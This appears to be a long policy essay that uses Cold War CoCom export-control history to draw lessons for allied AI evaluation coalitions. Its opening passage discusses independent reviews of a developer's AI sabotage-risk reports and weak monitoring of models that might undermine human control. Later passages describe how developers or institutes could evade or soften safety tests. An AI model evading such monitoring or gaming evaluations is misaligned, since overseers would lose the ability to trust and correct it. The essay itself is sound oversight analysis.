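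The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk of catastrophe low, mainly because the models had limited abilities. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

An ally that read only the public report could have reached the same conclusion for the wrong reason. If good monitoring keeps the risk low, the next model may be safe too, but if the risk is low because today's models are not capable enough to do much damage, it could rise with the next release.

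In November METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), this time after its staff had received extensive non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and said that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

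METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Governments should therefore expect some secrecy about AI tests to protect a developer's lead rather than to keep dangerous knowledge from attackers. A developer may also worry about sharing information with an ally that has AI companies of its own.

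Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to any reliance on private judgement while the science of these risks is so young. No settled methods exist for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, so an evaluator who vouches for a developer has no established standard to apply, and others cannot learn from evidence they never see. This is a serious objection to sharing verdicts without evidence, whether with governments or the public.

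This objection is less persuasive against letting a few outsiders see everything when full publication would be dangerous. In a March review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by one of its models, METR (2026) read passages missing from the public version and judged whether Anthropic had been justified in removing them. Allied governments could ask for the same right for their own testers, who would then at least know what was being withheld from their colleagues at home.

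## Defection and what it cost

A coalition can rely on its members' promises only if it can find out when somebody breaks them. Members and firms broke CoCom's rules in four main ways, which called for different remedies.

A firm that makes an illegal sale breaks its own country's law and deceives licensing officials, whereas in lax licensing the officials themselves approve an export that the agreed rules should have stopped. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes a Japanese case of lax licensing. A shipbuilder sold the Soviet Union its largest floating dock, which could lift 80,000 tons. Japan's Defense Agency warned that the Soviet military could use the dock, but the trade ministry, MITI, let the licence stand.

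Open refusal means that a government tells its partners it will not follow a rule. CoCom's rare national interest exceptions came closest to this. Silent withholding means that a government keeps back something its partners need to know. In 1976 an American firm, Cyril Bath, applied to sell the Soviet Union ten metal-forming presses. Washington refused, then changed its mind because France could supply similar machines, and asked CoCom for permission. Investigators learned that the French had already exported such presses without consulting CoCom. But France never admitted it, so CoCom rejected the American request, and Cyril Bath lost the sale even though it had followed the rules.

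A government that suspects an illegal sale and chooses not to investigate is harder to classify. It has approved nothing improper and can truthfully say that it has nothing to report. It is withholding information only if members must investigate honestly as well as report honestly, and CoCom's informal rules created no enforceable duty to investigate. According to Wrubel, the United States also overlooked its allies' evasions for years because it feared that pressure would break up CoCom. It stopped in 1987, over a sale that Japan had denied for much of the previous year.

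### Nine axes on two-axis papers

An American spy ring led by John Walker, who had served in the US Navy, told the Soviet Union that the Americans were tracking its submarines by their propeller noise. Soviet buyers then looked for Western machines that could cut quieter propellers. They approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm, in the autumn of 1979, according to *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* (Wicken 1988), a study for Norway's Institute for Defence Studies. Wako Koeki found them a supplier, Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics company Toshiba.

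Toshiba Machine agreed to sell four milling machines for $17 million. Each stood two storeys high, weighed at least 100 tonnes and could cut a propeller up to 11 metres across. The machines could move along nine axes at once, but CoCom allowed only two for sales to the Soviet bloc. The buyers insisted that Kongsberg, Norway's state-owned arms maker, supply the computers that controlled the machines. Kongsberg signed a contract for about $2 million in April 1981 and described its product as a two-axis controller.

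Toshiba Machine told MITI that it was exporting a two-axis model to a civilian electricity utility in Leningrad. That model did not appear in the company's sales brochures, but no inspector questioned the application. By Wrubel's figures, MITI had about ten people to oversee some 200,000 licences a year, or roughly 80 per person every working day. Customs officers in Japan and Norway checked papers but had no means of examining the machines. A Japanese newspaper later reported that a MITI official had written a memo showing Toshiba how to get round CoCom's rules.

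The Christian Science Monitor's *US ire grows as details of Toshiba Machine affair unfold* reports that the two firms altered the machines to a lower specification before shipping them in 1983, and that Kongsberg employees restored the forbidden functions in Leningrad. In 1984 Toshiba Machine sold four smaller five-axis machines for another $10.7 million, this time without Kongsberg, and called them drilling machines. American officials later thought that these, rather than the larger ones, had made the submarine propellers.

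### A letter from Moscow

Kumagai, Wako Koeki's Moscow representative, lost his job and reportedly asked for money to keep quiet. When nobody paid, he wrote to CoCom in December 1985 and described the sale. Pentagon officials maintained that they had discovered the sale from a series of clues, and King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case* mentions one, that Soviet submarines had become quieter. Neither account credits licensing officials with the discovery.

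According to *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a CIA analyst's personal account in the agency's journal, the United States presented its early intelligence to Japan in the first half of 1986, and Japan denied the allegations. In December an American under secretary of defense returned with better evidence, which Japan also rejected, using information from Toshiba.

MITI had opened an inquiry early in 1986, but Toshiba Machine's employees destroyed documents and lied to the ministry, apparently with their president's approval, and it closed the case. In January 1987 the United States presented its evidence at a CoCom meeting in Paris. Norway was investigating seriously by March. Japan began a proper investigation only after the American press published the story, and admitted the violation that summer.

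MITI's lax licensing was by then years in the past. Its new error was to receive a specific warning and let Toshiba, the suspect, answer it. Whether or not MITI's officials believed Toshiba, they gave their partners a confident denial with no independent evidence to support it.

The delay probably also helped the defendants. Japanese law allowed three years to prosecute, and the limit for the shipments had passed before the police arrested anyone. An honest inquiry in early 1986 could have caught at least the second shipment in time. In 1988 a Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine and two executives only of supplying parts and software after the sale. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reports that the court fined the company 2 million yen, about $15,700, and suspended both executives' prison sentences. The fine was less than 0.1 per cent of the $27.7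 million the Soviet Union paid for the machines. In Norway, where the limit was two years, some Kongsberg employees escaped prosecution.

### The French machine

Toshiba faced the loss of American sales worth $2.3 billion a year. It hired lawyers to investigate its subsidiary, and in September 1987 they reported an explanation for the sale. According to Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*, the Soviet Union had offered to buy advanced milling machines from Toshiba Machine in the mid-1970s. The company refused, then watched a French rival, Ratier-Forest, apparently take the order. When its engineers reached the Leningrad shipyard in 1983, they reported seeing a machine from the French firm Forest Line, and some said it was cutting a "very twisted propeller" suited to a quiet submarine.

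Toshiba had a reason to share the blame, but Norwegian police also named Forest Line among several European companies that had diverted technology, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Probing Illegal Exports to Soviet Union*. Norway was trying to avoid sanctions, so it also had a reason to spread the blame. Forest Line's parent company said it knew of no such sale but could not rule one out before 1982. Lind and Mastanduno treat the French sale as established and report that the French government excused it by saying that the machines were only "slightly above" the limits and that CoCom "did not work very well".

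If Toshiba's account is right, the company held back while it thought others were doing the same and sold once it thought they were not. France's concealment may then have done as much harm as the sale itself. If France had declared the sale, CoCom's members could have argued about it and perhaps revised the limit or compensated the firms that had obeyed the limit. Instead, by its account, Toshiba found out privately and concluded that others were not following the rules.

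Kongsberg had been breaking the rules for longer. It sold 140 computerized devices between 1974 and 1984, according to a Norwegian police report summarized in the Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told*, most of them through other European firms that fitted them to their own machines. Wicken found that most of Kongsberg's illegal exports controlled three axes, one more than the limit, and hardly improved Soviet production. Three orders for five-axis and nine-axis equipment were much more serious. He attributes them partly to the computer division's being close to bankruptcy. Many European engineers also regarded CoCom's rules as protection for American industry, and Kongsberg specialized in the advanced controllers that it could not legally sell in the East.

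### Sledgehammers and reforms

Members of Congress smashed Toshiba radios with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and the Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban most imports from Toshiba. The Reagan administration opposed the ban because it might provoke retaliation and make allies less willing to take part in CoCom. American companies that bought from Toshiba lobbied against it too. Apple, for instance, had no other supplier for one of its printers.

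The law that Congress passed in August 1988 was milder. Marks (2023) reports in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* that it barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg from the American market for three years. Toshiba itself lost only its US government business for those three years. The law also let the Attorney General sue foreign violators for the cost of restoring American "military preparedness".

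The harm alone probably doesn't explain this reaction. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, point out that there was no comparable response to other diversions, including one of VAX computers in 1983 that helped Soviet missile and aerospace design. Wicken emphasizes American anger over the trade deficit with Japan. He also thinks the Pentagon's technology security office publicized the case because it was losing a fight in Washington to keep export controls strict.

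The reforms were still substantial. Japan raised the maximum prison sentence from three years to five, extended the time limit for prosecutions to five years, and set out to double its inspectors to about 80. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and proposed a ten-year time limit for prosecutions, random checks on firms, and an increase of about half in its licensing staff of only six. Toshiba required its roughly 300 subsidiaries to get the parent company's approval before selling strategic goods. Nearly three years after the scandal, the National Academies found Japan's controls far more rigorous than ever before. Exposure changed behaviour even though the court's penalty was trivial. The main reason was probably the threat of losing the American market.

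### How much quieter did the submarines become?

American politicians claimed that the machines had cut the noise of Soviet submarines to a twentieth of its former level. A Pentagon official estimated that the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development and that the United States would have to spend $25–30 billion to catch up. Other estimates were closer to $10 billion, and Marks cites one of $8 billion.

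The main evidence was timing. In the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*, a US government source conceded that the French equipment had been there first but said the submarines "started to get silent only after the Toshiba stuff went in". Other American officials contradicted this, and by the Tokyo trial the US government had given conflicting accounts of whether the propellers became quieter before or after the sale.

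Wicken collected arguments that the effect was smaller. Soviet submarines had been getting quieter since the second half of the 1960s. Researchers at Norway's defence research institute estimated that their noise fell by about half every three years. At that rate, noise would fall to a twentieth in 13 years, so the improvement that Congress blamed on Toshiba could have happened by about 1980, before any of the machines arrived. However, the institute had worked closely with Kongsberg for decades, and its estimate favoured the firm's interests.

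Submarine noise also comes from sources other than the propeller. In 1985 Norway's chief of defence said that diesel submarines had become too quiet for ordinary listening equipment, while nuclear submarines could still be heard. Both have hulls and propellers, so Wicken inferred that most of the remaining noise came from the nuclear submarines' machinery, which better milling machines would not quiet. Soviet engineers apparently already knew the right shape for a quiet propeller, and skilled workers could finish one by hand, as American yards still largely did.

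But hand finishing is slow, and the Soviet navy had around 300 submarines. The machines let the shipyard produce good propellers faster and in larger numbers. The US Navy's assessment is compatible with this. Melvyn Paisley, an assistant secretary of the navy, said that the Soviets had mostly not stolen or bought their submarine advances from the United States, but he thought production technology was one of two areas where transfers had mattered.

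The sale most likely spread quiet propellers through the fleet sooner than would otherwise have happened. That would have been a real military loss, but it would not justify a damage estimate that attributes all the quieting to two companies.

### What CoCom achieved

The effect of a 44-year embargo is even harder to assess than that of this one well-documented sale. Lind and Mastanduno collect the main estimates, nearly all of which come from people with a stake in the answer.

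Philip Hanson, a scholar of the Soviet economy, had the least to gain. In 1981 he judged that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power because it helped to delay progress, but he did not say how large the effect was.

In 1978 Maurice Mountain estimated that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. Mountain had directed the Defense Department's export control effort, so he was assessing his own work. The estimate also leaves unclear how much of the lead he credited to the controls.

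The CIA's best-known figure on evasion comes from its deputy director, John McMahon, who said in 1982 that Soviet intelligence services had obtained about 75 per cent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. The scale of their effort makes this plausible. The KGB had set up a department for acquiring technology, Directorate T, in 1963, and by the early 1980s about a thousand of its officers were stealing technology around the world. About sixty of them worked from the Soviet consulate near Silicon Valley. They bribed customs officials, placed agents in Western firms and set up dummy companies.

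However, the 75 per cent is a share of what the Soviet Union acquired, and doesn't measure how much it failed to acquire. If the embargo had had no effect, Soviet firms could have bought everything openly, and the spies' share would have been close to zero. A high share could therefore mean that the controls were blocking legal trade. McMahon's figure also included information that the intelligence services had collected openly. And an intelligence agency that wants money and attention for counterintelligence has reason to stress how much foreign spies steal.

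The Pentagon made the gloomiest estimate, calculating that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. It drew on the Farewell documents, papers from inside Directorate T that a Soviet source had passed to the West. They were excellent evidence of what the Soviet Union was trying to get. But the Pentagon had an interest in finding that the lead had shrunk, because it was campaigning for stricter controls.

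Its figures also seem inconsistent with Mountain's. He put the electronics lead in 1978 at two to five years, while the Pentagon's later calculation implies it was closer to ten. The two may have measured different products or stages of production. If they measured the same thing, Mountain's figure would mean that the lead hardly changed, or even grew, over the years when the Pentagon thought it had collapsed.

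### The trouble with Soviet factories

A deeper problem with all these estimates is that the Soviet economy was bad at using foreign technology. Factory managers had to meet production quotas, and installing unfamiliar equipment put the quota at risk. Engineers who copied a Western plant often finished after the West had adopted newer technology. In one chemical works, the managers made British suppliers rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified the number of turns, the direction, and the use of both hands.

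Soviet organizations also competed with one another for smuggled goods. According to Galeev and Sastry, a truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee might all pursue the same IBM computer.

Suppose, for example, that Soviet engineers need six years to copy an American chip once they have a sample, and the embargo delays the sample by two years. Soviet industry ends up eight years behind, but it would still be six years behind without the embargo. Anybody who credits the controls with the whole gap therefore overstates their effect fourfold. An analyst who sees only the eight-year gap cannot tell how much of it the embargo caused, because nobody could observe how Soviet industry would have developed under free trade.

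The same weakness undermines estimates of how much evasion harmed the West. In the example, spies who delivered every sample on the day of its release would narrow the gap by only two years. The Pentagon blamed acquisitions for narrowing the actual gap by about six years. That could be right only if the controls had previously added at least six years to the gap, which is more than Mountain's entire lead, or if the stolen designs had made Soviet engineers much faster at copying. The second is possible, but most of the evidence on Soviet factories suggests otherwise. The CIA's figure has a similar problem, since counting stolen machines does not show how many of them worked properly in a Soviet plant.

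The evidence therefore supports little more than Hanson's cautious "probably". CoCom made some technology slower and more expensive to get, and the Soviet economy turned modest delays into long ones. Lind and Mastanduno go further and think economic inefficiency was perhaps the most important cause of the gap. Nobody has shown that CoCom delayed the Soviet Union by any particular number of years.

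### Defection in an evaluation coalition

Governments that promised to share AI test results and act on them could break their promises in the same ways CoCom's members did. Members of such an agreement would need to look in different places for each kind of breach.

| Kind of defection | What it might look like | How partners could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| A firm's deception | A developer submits a weaker version for testing than the one it releases | Repeat the tests after release; protect staff who report it |
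| Lax approval | An institute clears a model after a few attempts with a small computing budget | Read the record of test conditions; rerun a sample of tasks |
| Open refusal | A government allows a release despite a partner's warning | The release itself, if it is public |
| Silent withholding | An institute softens a result before showing it to partners | Agree on the test plan beforehand; inspect the raw logs |
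| Choosing not to look | A government hears of a dangerous ability and orders no test | Set a deadline for answering a partner's evidence |

A developer could deceive testers much as Toshiba Machine deceived MITI. The company's machines had fewer working functions when they left Japan than they later had in Leningrad. A developer might likewise submit a model without certain tools and add them at release. The testers could record a digital fingerprint of the model's parameters and check it against the released version. That would catch a substituted model, but it would miss new tools, a larger computing budget or a filter that the developer had switched off. Repeating the dangerous tasks on the released product is a better check, although customers are already using it by then.

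A public release despite a warning would be the easiest breach to see, but it would be a breach only if the government concerned had promised to heed the warning or at least to consult first. The AI institutes' governments have not made such promises to one another. A developer could also give the model privately to a few customers, and partners might not learn of it for months.

Softened results would be the hardest to catch because nobody has to lie. The imaginary model solved 40 of 100 hacking tasks with one attempt each and about 60 with five. An institute that ran both tests could send its partners only the lower score, which would be accurate. If a partner later got 60, the institute could plausibly say that the two teams had used different methods. Partners could prevent this by agreeing before the test on the number of attempts and on which scores everybody would receive. An institute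 that left out the five-attempt score would then have broken a specific promise. Visiting staff could also watch the test or read the logs, if the developer allowed it.

Japan's denials suggest two rules for governments that are reluctant to investigate. A member that receives evidence from a partner should have to reply by a fixed date and base its reply on more than the accused firm's word. For an AI model, the member would have to run the disputed test itself or let the partner run it.

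The coalition would also have to decide how much evidence should trigger a response. In August 1987 the CIA told American officials that it had strong but inconclusive evidence that Toshiba, the parent company, had transferred microelectronics technology to Eastern Europe. Japan denied any wrongdoing. *The Toshiba Case* says that a senior Pentagon official wanted the agency to report only what it could prove in court. Courts need that standard before they punish anyone, but partners who applied it to warnings would receive very few. The paper also finds that officials in Washington sped up, restricted or leaked the intelligence depending on which policy it supported. Allies could expect officials to treat AI evaluation results the same way. A coalition could limit the damage by letting inconclusive evidence trigger a joint test but not a penalty.

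Insiders may matter as much as any of these rules. Kumagai seems to have acted out of resentment, but he exposed what two governments' licensing systems had missed. A legal right to report concealed results to a partner institute, for example, could give employees of developers and institutes a safer and more respectable way to come forward.

### When a leak can be copied

The historical estimates lose much of their meaning when applied to AI, because thieves can copy a model's weights (its trained parameters) as often as they like, while the eight Toshiba machines could cut only a limited number of propellers a year.

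Counts of diverted goods are the least useful measure to carry over to AI. Each diverted controller equipped another machine, so 140 were more worrying than 14. Stolen model weights can be copied, so a security agency that stopped 99 thefts out of 100 might have achieved almost nothing, and a figure like the CIA's 75 per cent would be little use.

The dispute over Soviet propellers was largely about production capacity. Someone holding a stolen AI model can add capacity by renting more computers. The Pentagon's cost estimates also assumed a single navy whose submarines the Americans could count and study. After a leak of model weights, nobody could be sure who held copies or what they were using them for, so a comparable estimate would be impossible.

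Estimates of lead time still partly apply to AI. Someone who steals a model gains its capabilities at once, but does not necessarily learn how to train the next one. Estimates like Mountain's and the Pentagon's could therefore still describe a country's lead in building models, though not its lead in having them. Hanson's judgement is harder to apply to AI, because the delay he saw depended partly on factories struggling to use what they received, while a stolen model is ready to run and can help explain how to use it.

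The time partners take to uncover a breach matters more for model weights than it did for machine tools. About four years passed between the first Toshiba deliveries and Japan's admission, but the Americans could still spend the next decade improving their listening equipment. Inspectors could in principle have found the machines, and the Soviet Union would have needed spare parts for them. An inquiry into stolen weights might identify the thief just as surely, but it could not get the copies back.

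## Commercial pressure and American leverage over allies

CoCom's members used the same control list, but it cost some of them far more than others. In 1985 Japan and the European Community sold the Soviet bloc about $16 billion of manufactured goods, while the United States sold well under $1 billion, according to Finan's *Estimate of Direct Economic Costs Associated with U.S. National Security Controls*. American firms had largely given up on that market, so when Washington proposed a tighter list, the restrictions would fall mostly on other countries' exports.

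The allies also judged the danger differently. Washington opposed Soviet expansion everywhere, while West European governments did not want to give up détente in Europe over what Moscow did elsewhere. According to the CIA's *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline* (1982), West European governments believed trade made Soviet behaviour more responsible. Most of the countries supplying equipment for the pipeline also had unemployment close to its highest level since the 1930s.

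American exporters therefore wanted Washington to loosen its controls to the allied level, while the Pentagon wanted the allies to match the stricter American controls.

### Foreign availability

Exporters' main argument against strict controls was foreign availability. If a buyer could get an equivalent item from a supplier outside the controls, they said, refusing a licence only gave the sale to a competitor. Their favourite example was Caterpillar, which made tractors that lower pipe into trenches. In *Export Control Policy*, Hirsch (1987) reports that Caterpillar's share of the Soviet market fell from 85 per cent in 1978 to about 15 per cent in 1984. While Caterpillar waited for licences, the Soviet Union bought most of these tractors from the Japanese firm Komatsu.

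In 1969, Congress first asked officials to take foreign availability into account. According to Hirsch, no control on sales to the Eastern bloc was removed for this reason until March 1987, when the Commerce Department lifted the one on a machine for making silicon wafers.

The argument is weaker if the foreign product is worse or its maker cannot produce enough of it. Diplomats may also be able to persuade the other supplier to hold back, which nobody tried with Switzerland before the Bryant grinder sale.

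### The $9.3 billion estimate

In 1987 a panel of the US National Academies estimated that national security export controls had cost the American economy $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985. Finan, an economic consultant, did the calculation.

| Component | Billions of dollars | How Finan estimated it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost exports to Western countries | 5.9 | Extrapolated from one industry |
| Lost exports to the Soviet bloc | 1.4 | Assumed that American firms could win about a tenth of the trade in less sensitive goods |
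| Refused licences | 0.5 | Added up the refused exports |
| Paperwork | 0.5 | Surveyed firms |
| Lost research spending | 0.5 | Took a share of lost sales |
| Lost profits | 0.5 | Took a share of lost sales |

Nearly two-thirds of the total came from trade with Western countries, where customers could avoid American delays and conditions by buying elsewhere. But Finan had trade data on the effect of controls for only one industry, analytic instruments, whose exports had changed by 7 to 12 per cent when American licensing practice changed. He assumed a 10 per cent loss on individually licensed exports to most CoCom countries and adjusted it for other destinations using scores based partly on interviews. He assumed half that rate for exports under bulk licences. He called the result an order-of-magnitude estimate.

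Richard Perle, who had run export control policy at the Pentagon, called the conclusion "complete rubbish". In the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*, he dismissed the panel as "largely interested parties". The panel did include executives from Hewlett-Packard and General Electric, but its chairman was a former Air Force chief of staff and one member was a former defense secretary.

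Lichenstein (1987), in *How Export Controls Defend the National Interest*, objected more specifically that in 1984 the government had refused licences on national security grounds for less than 0.03 per cent of American exports. This only slightly weakens Finan's estimate, which attributed most of the loss to customers who avoided American suppliers in the first place.

A better objection comes from economists such as Elwell (2000), who argues in *Export Controls* that lost sales overstate the cost to a country because the workers and factories involved can make something else. He thought the real loss was probably 5 to 35 per cent of the lost sales. For Finan's $7.3 billion of lost exports, that would be $0.4 billion to $2.6 billion. Finan also counted some money twice, by including research funding and profits as well as the sales they come from. But he left out the long-term cost of customers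 learning to avoid American suppliers.

The total is therefore unreliable, but Finan's analysis of where the costs fell is more useful. Controls helped security most when they covered the most militarily important goods, for which buyers had few other sources, and did the most commercial harm when they covered ordinary goods that foreign firms could also supply. By his estimate, 94 per cent of the trade that needed a licence fell below the most sensitive category.

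### Threats to aid and re-export controls

Washington could narrow the gap between its own controls and its allies' by putting pressure on allied governments or by regulating their firms directly. It took the first approach in the Battle Act of 1951, which threatened to end American economic aid to any country that would not help keep strategic goods from the Soviet Union.

The allies did cooperate, though Mastanduno attributed this more to the Korean War than to the threat. Wallerstein and Snyder add that European governments then cared more about rebuilding their economies than about trade with the East, so Washington was asking them to give up fairly little. Wallerstein and Snyder record no allied backlash like the one in 1982. The threat lost its force as Europe recovered and stopped needing aid, and Congress repealed the act in 1979.

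A re-export control is a national rule that still applies to a product after it is exported and binds foreign firms that resell or use it. For example, a West German firm that built an American computer into a control system might need American as well as West German permission to sell the system to India. Lichenstein defended these rules by arguing that American security suffers just as much when the Soviet Union gets a technology from an ally as when it gets it from the United States. He was writing soon after the Toshiba scandal, when allied enforcement was easy to criticize. Opponents replied that the rules infringed other countries' sovereignty and that few foreign firms obeyed them.

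Nobody seems to have measured how many diversions the rules prevented. Foreign manufacturers could avoid the rules by designing out American parts, a practice called "de-Americanization". Wallerstein and Snyder concede that the evidence for it was largely anecdotal.

### The Siberian pipeline

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union was building a 4,650-kilometre pipeline to carry Siberian gas towards Western Europe. European firms had contracts to supply the turbines to pump the gas, which needed rotors from General Electric. In December 1981 the Polish government imposed martial law. President Reagan blamed Moscow and banned American firms from selling oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, which stopped General Electric from delivering the rotors.

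A French firm, Alsthom-Atlantique, could make the same rotors under licence from General Electric. In June 1982 Reagan closed this gap by extending the ban to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign firms that used American licences. The order applied to contracts that European firms had already signed with their governments' approval.

France ordered its firms to deliver, and Britain used its legal powers to require the same. By October, French, British, Italian and German companies had defied the ban, according to *Soviet Gas Pipeline* (Hardt and Gold, 1982). Washington at first cut off two firms in France from all American products and technology. About a week later it limited the penalty to oil and gas equipment, though the Treasury Secretary denied that Washington was backing down, according to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. softens ban*.

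CIA analysts thought the sanctions would delay the pipeline by about a year. The Soviet Union could still begin deliveries on time through existing pipelines, and its main customers had agreed to buy the gas for 25 years.

Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November 1982. In a radio address published by the Reagan Library (1982), he said the allies had agreed to sign no new contracts for Soviet gas while they studied alternatives, to strengthen controls on strategic goods, and to work towards common policies on export credit. France said it was not a party to the agreement. In his diary, Reagan (1982) called the deal "more effective than our pipe line sanctions".

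Defenders of the sanctions credit them with a further agreement in 1983, which limited Soviet gas to 30 per cent of West European consumption. Hirsch quotes officials who thought the Soviet share would otherwise have reached 50 to 60 per cent. The limit may have prevented a second pipeline later, but it probably changed little in the 1980s. The share was about 25 per cent by 1987, and in August 1982, before either agreement, the CIA had projected that the new pipeline would bring it to nearly a quarter by 1990.

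The damage to the alliance is easier to identify. Britain, France and others passed "blocking statutes", which forbade firms on their territory to obey another country's extraterritorial rules. Wallerstein and Snyder write that afterwards no other country agreed to require permission for re-exports or to make intrusive checks on how buyers used dual-use goods. In their view the dispute "poisoned the well" in CoCom for years, because allies stopped distinguishing Washington's own foreign policy aims from the aims they shared with it. European companies told the National Academies' panel that they were switching suppliers, more because of American unreliability than because of cost or delay.

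By these accounts, Washington gained a one-year delay and some promises it might have won by negotiation, but it created lasting suspicion of the controls it cared about most.

### From turbine rotors to chipmaking machines

The foreign direct product rule goes further than a ban on reselling American parts. It applies American controls to items made abroad with American technology or software, or with equipment that American technology or software produced. Lind and Mastanduno date the rule to 1959, but it became a major instrument only in the recent campaign against China's chip industry.

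In December 2024 the Commerce Department extended the rule to certain foreign chipmaking equipment containing any American-origin chip. That category included chips made with American machines, and so effectively every chip in the world, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a study from CSIS, a Washington research institute.

The rule was meant to stop Chinese firms from getting controlled equipment through foreign partners. It gives Washington more leverage than the pipeline ban did, because American companies dominate chip-design software and several kinds of chipmaking equipment, which manufacturers in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would struggle to replace. But the Biden administration gave waivers to the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix so they could keep supplying their factories in China. Lind and Mastanduno conclude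 that the administration put coalition solidarity ahead of the embargo's effectiveness. Smuggling has weakened the controls too, and they cite reports of $1 billion in Nvidia chips reaching China illegally under the second Trump administration.

The United States also wanted its allies to adopt their own controls. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japanese firms make other essential equipment. The three governments reportedly reached a deal, which the Netherlands and Japan carried out under their own laws.

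In June 2023 the Netherlands began requiring licences for advanced chipmaking equipment that it had not previously controlled. It relied on Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation, which lets a member state control unlisted goods on public security grounds. Japan announced licence requirements for 23 types of equipment the same year, under its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949.

The Dutch and Japanese rules name the equipment they control and leave officials to decide on each licence. Neither government copied the American system. CSIS found that no ally had a meaningful equivalent of the direct product rule, and that only Taiwan, in part, had controls on advanced chipmaking that applied to China as a whole.

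China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, adapted to the loss of ASML's best machines by importing more of its older ones. It has used them to make chips for Huawei, though it gets fewer usable chips than TSMC does. In 2025 the Trump administration pressed the Netherlands and Japan to stop ASML and Tokyo Electron from servicing their machines in Chinese factories.

By late 2026 the EU's dual-use list also covered some chipmaking equipment and advanced chips. Exporters in every member state need a licence for listed equipment, so the Netherlands no longer has to rely on a national measure to control it. National officials still decide whether to grant the licence.

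### "Light switch" diplomacy and the H20

In 1979 George Shultz, then a businessman, complained in *Business Week* of "light switch diplomacy". The Carter administration was using export licences to reward or punish Soviet behaviour, even for goods that CoCom allowed. An official paper in the CIA's *Papers for SIG-IEP Circulation* describes the administration's controls on oil and gas equipment as a "flexible tool of foreign policy". Officials approved every application until late 1980, when they revoked a licence for a factory to make drill bits. Companies could not plan around a policy that might change with the next crisis. In 1982 Shultz, by then Secretary of State, negotiated the end of the pipeline sanctions.

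Nvidia designed the H20 chip for the Chinese market to comply with American export controls. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted it anyway, along with American chip-design software. By August the administration had allowed sales of both again, reportedly in exchange for looser Chinese controls on critical minerals.

Lifting the H20 restriction in exchange for minerals makes it harder for a Dutch minister to tell ASML that it must give up Chinese sales for the sake of security. Either the chip was dangerous enough to restrict in April and remained so in August, or the restriction had been a bargaining move from the beginning. China also has reason to expect that withholding minerals will work again. Supporters of the exchange could reasonably argue that American industry needed the minerals more than China needed the H20.

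Reagan also bargained with a control, lifting the pipeline sanctions in return for his allies' promises of stricter controls, whereas in 2025 the United States made its deal with the country it was trying to restrict.

### When a restriction moves the customers

AI developers gain from releasing first, since customers who build products around one model may be slow to change. A developer that is eight weeks ahead of its nearest rival and spends six of them on safety tests the rival skips gives up three-quarters of its lead. If both have to wait six weeks, it keeps its full lead. Finan similarly thought that export controls would have had very little effect on competition if every CoCom member had applied them identically. As long as testing is mostly voluntary, a cautious developer can't be sure that its rivals will wait too.

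Even a binding rule among allies would leave out developers elsewhere, including the Chinese companies that publish the best open-weight models. In UK AISI's tests, leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. Foreign availability is more complete here than it was for the pipelaying tractors the Soviet Union could buy from Komatsu. The Japanese government could in principle have stopped Komatsu, which had to build and ship every machine, but a developer can't withdraw a published model once others have copied it, even under government pressure.

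The best argument against restriction begins with customers who don't need the newest model. A Brazilian hospital group that wants help with patient records can use one that is seven months old. If American developers turn it away, it can install a Chinese model and may never return, as Caterpillar failed to win back its Soviet business after the pipeline sanctions ended. The coalition also loses oversight, because no developer can monitor a downloaded copy for misuse. Nor does restriction stop a criminal whose plan needs only abilities that open-weight models already have.

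On this view, once a model from outside the group can do the same job at a similar cost, a restriction by members merely sends customers to that model. Such models probably already exist for most everyday uses.

### What a lead of months can buy

The best argument for restriction is that a short delay can be valuable if somebody uses it. A year's delay mattered little to a pipeline with 25-year contracts, but defenders can use a delay to remove software flaws before attackers get the same tool.

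Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and an open-weight model will match it in seven months. If only defenders have the new model and they fix 150 flaws a month, they will finish just before attackers catch up. If they fix 40 a month, 720 flaws will remain. If the developer releases the model to everyone at once, attackers can start on all 1,000 immediately. The seven-month head start could therefore prevent nearly all of the harm or little of it, depending on how fast people install repairs. Developers could also give defenders a similar head start with each new model, so attackers might stay behind even though each restriction was temporary.

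Biological weapons are a harder case. If a vaccine or better outbreak detection takes years to develop, a seven-month delay removes seven months of exposure but does not reduce the danger after that. The delay may still be worthwhile because the possible harm is so large, but members could not present it as a solution.

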